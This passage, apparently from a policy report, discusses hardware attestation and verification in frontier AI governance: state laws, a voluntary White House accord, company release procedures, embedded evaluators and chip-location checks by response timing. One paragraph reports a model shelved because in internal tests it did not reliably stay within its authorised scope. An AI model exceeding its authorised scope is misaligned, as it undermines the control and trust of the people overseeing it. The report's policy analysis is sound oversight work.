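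Illinois bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payments that depend on the audit's result. It still allows ordinary fees and does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free credits would count as one. Attestation can show which model an investigator used, but it can't make the investigator independent of whoever paid for the model.

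Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that the Illinois law largely tracks New York's RAISE Act and California's earlier SB 53, with similar requirements for frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. Neither of the older laws requires a yearly independent audit, but both require developers to describe how they use outside assessors. An attested test could make that description easier to believe.

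On 29 September 2026, the White House and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor under the accord could accept attested results, but would need to consider that NVIDIA, whose root key most GPU reports depend on, signed the same agreement as the developers that buy its chips.

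### How OpenAI and Anthropic decide on a release

OpenAI and Anthropic both keep the final decision on deployment. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff write reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, an internal safety group reviews them and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. A board committee oversees the process. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, centres on risk reports and published safety roadmaps.

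Company procedures can stop a release. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. But outsiders learn of such a decision only if the company announces it or somebody leaks it, and they can't easily check the tests behind it.

The companies' 2026 promises about *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a developer, could change that. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to them without waiting for its competitors. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

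Embedded evaluators could make attestation considerably stronger by carrying out the regular on-site checks needed to make reports from a developer's own data centre credible. Attestation would let the evaluators confirm that the released service matched what they had examined, without watching every machine. They would still have no say in the deployment decision unless the company's procedure required their signature.

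The signatures that these companies already provide prove much less than a hardware report. *Beyond Training* explains that Anthropic, for instance, signs the blocks of text in which Claude reasons before answering. When a customer sends a block back, Anthropic can confirm that Claude wrote it and nobody has altered it. The signature comes from Anthropic's own systems, so an authority that doubted Anthropic would learn little from it.

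### Where a chip is and what it may run

The US proposals closest to requiring chips to report on themselves are aimed at smuggling. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require makers of AI chips to add location-verification technology to the chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025), but it had not become law by mid-July. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to add it to the yearly defence bill, whose passage was also uncertain. NVIDIA's requirement that foreign providers use Fleet Intelligence is company policy and does not depend on the bill.

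The most practical way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it answers. A server at a known place sends a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, a total time of $t$ milliseconds limits the distance to

$$d \le \frac{300\,t}{2} \text{ kilometres}$$

If a server in Singapore receives the chip's answer within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds. A slow answer is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because a busy network could also have caused the delay.

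*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen such servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary in favour of the bill, notes that the method's developers have demonstrated it on NVIDIA's H100. The method depends on the chip's key staying secret. Someone who had copied the key could answer from a computer near the server while the chip was in another country.

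Even with a perfect location check, an approver could not tell whether a model may be deployed, because a chip in a permitted data centre can run a model that every attestor has refused. A smuggled chip can also run an approved model with all its filters on. An export authority wants to know whether a chip has left the country where its buyer was allowed to use it, while the attestors are deciding about a model and its safeguards.

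Location can still be one condition of an approval, for example if the attestors approved a model only for guarded data centres in certain countries. A timing check could help verify that condition, but knowing that a chip is within 600 kilometres of Singapore doesn't identify the building or who controls it. Cloud region settings are even weaker evidence because, according to *Beyond Training*, they record where a service accepted and routed a request, which doesn't prove where the hardware processed it.

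### How ready attestation is for regulators

Two 2026 surveys by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester rate how soon regulators could use attestation. Because they share an author, they are not independent opinions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* appeared in April and deals mainly with training, while *Beyond Training* appeared in September and covers models in use.

| Mechanism | April survey | September survey |
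|---|---|---|
| Attesting what runs in a TEE | Requires research and development | Near-term, about 2 to 3 years |
| Remote attestation built on commercial TEEs | Near-term | Not rated separately |
| A hardware-backed certificate for each answer | Not rated | Requires research, about 5 to 10 years |
| Reports of test results | Not rated | Available now if unsigned; about 5 to 10 years if attested |
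| Several parties' keys needed to start a training run | Speculative | Not rated |

The more favourable September rating is for an easier task, attesting a model in use, which may involve only a few GPUs, whereas a large training run can involve thousands. The April survey gave a lower rating mainly because confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support several GPUs at once. NVIDIA has since added support for groups of eight GPUs, which removes part of that objection, but it still applies to training across many servers.

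The April rating also conflicts with the survey's own definition of "requires R&D" as lacking working prototypes, since Laminator had attested training and evaluation on small models two years earlier. Elsewhere, the survey lists TEE attestation among the best tools for domestic regulation, all of which it describes as deployable now or in the near term. The rating makes more sense as a judgement about frontier training runs and determined attackers than about a test on a single machine.

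*Beyond Training* concludes that product decisions, not missing technology, are holding back attestation of models in use. Cloud companies already rent out the protected machines this requires, but the OpenAI and Anthropic documentation that Ansari saved in May 2026 described no confidential version of either company's model service. A regulator that required such a version could therefore expect companies to comply within two or three years.

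The estimate of five to ten years for attested test results looks too cautious. It was based on the major vendors' products, none of which signed evaluation results. Google's pilot, announced in August, produced attested test results for a commercial model, and PAL\*M's prototype attested full benchmark runs. Regulators still lack an agreed format, trusted reference values and a way to deal with developers who control the hardware. Developing these could take years, but it doesn't depend on a scientific breakthrough.

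Both surveys are also less precise than their scales suggest. For *Beyond Training*, a second person rated seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. The April survey also estimates that new mechanisms built into chips, such as meters that count calculations, would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and a further 4 years to reach widespread use. An authority that wants attested tests doesn't have to wait for those mechanisms.

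The April survey gives its lowest rating, speculative, to the arrangement most like multi-party approval, in which a training run can't start without several parties' keys. It gives this rating because nobody has built a prototype or settled who should sign and what happens if a signatory doesn't respond. Requiring several signatures before releasing a finished model's key is technically much easier, since companies already sell the key-release part. Both questions about signatories would remain, and no current law covers them.
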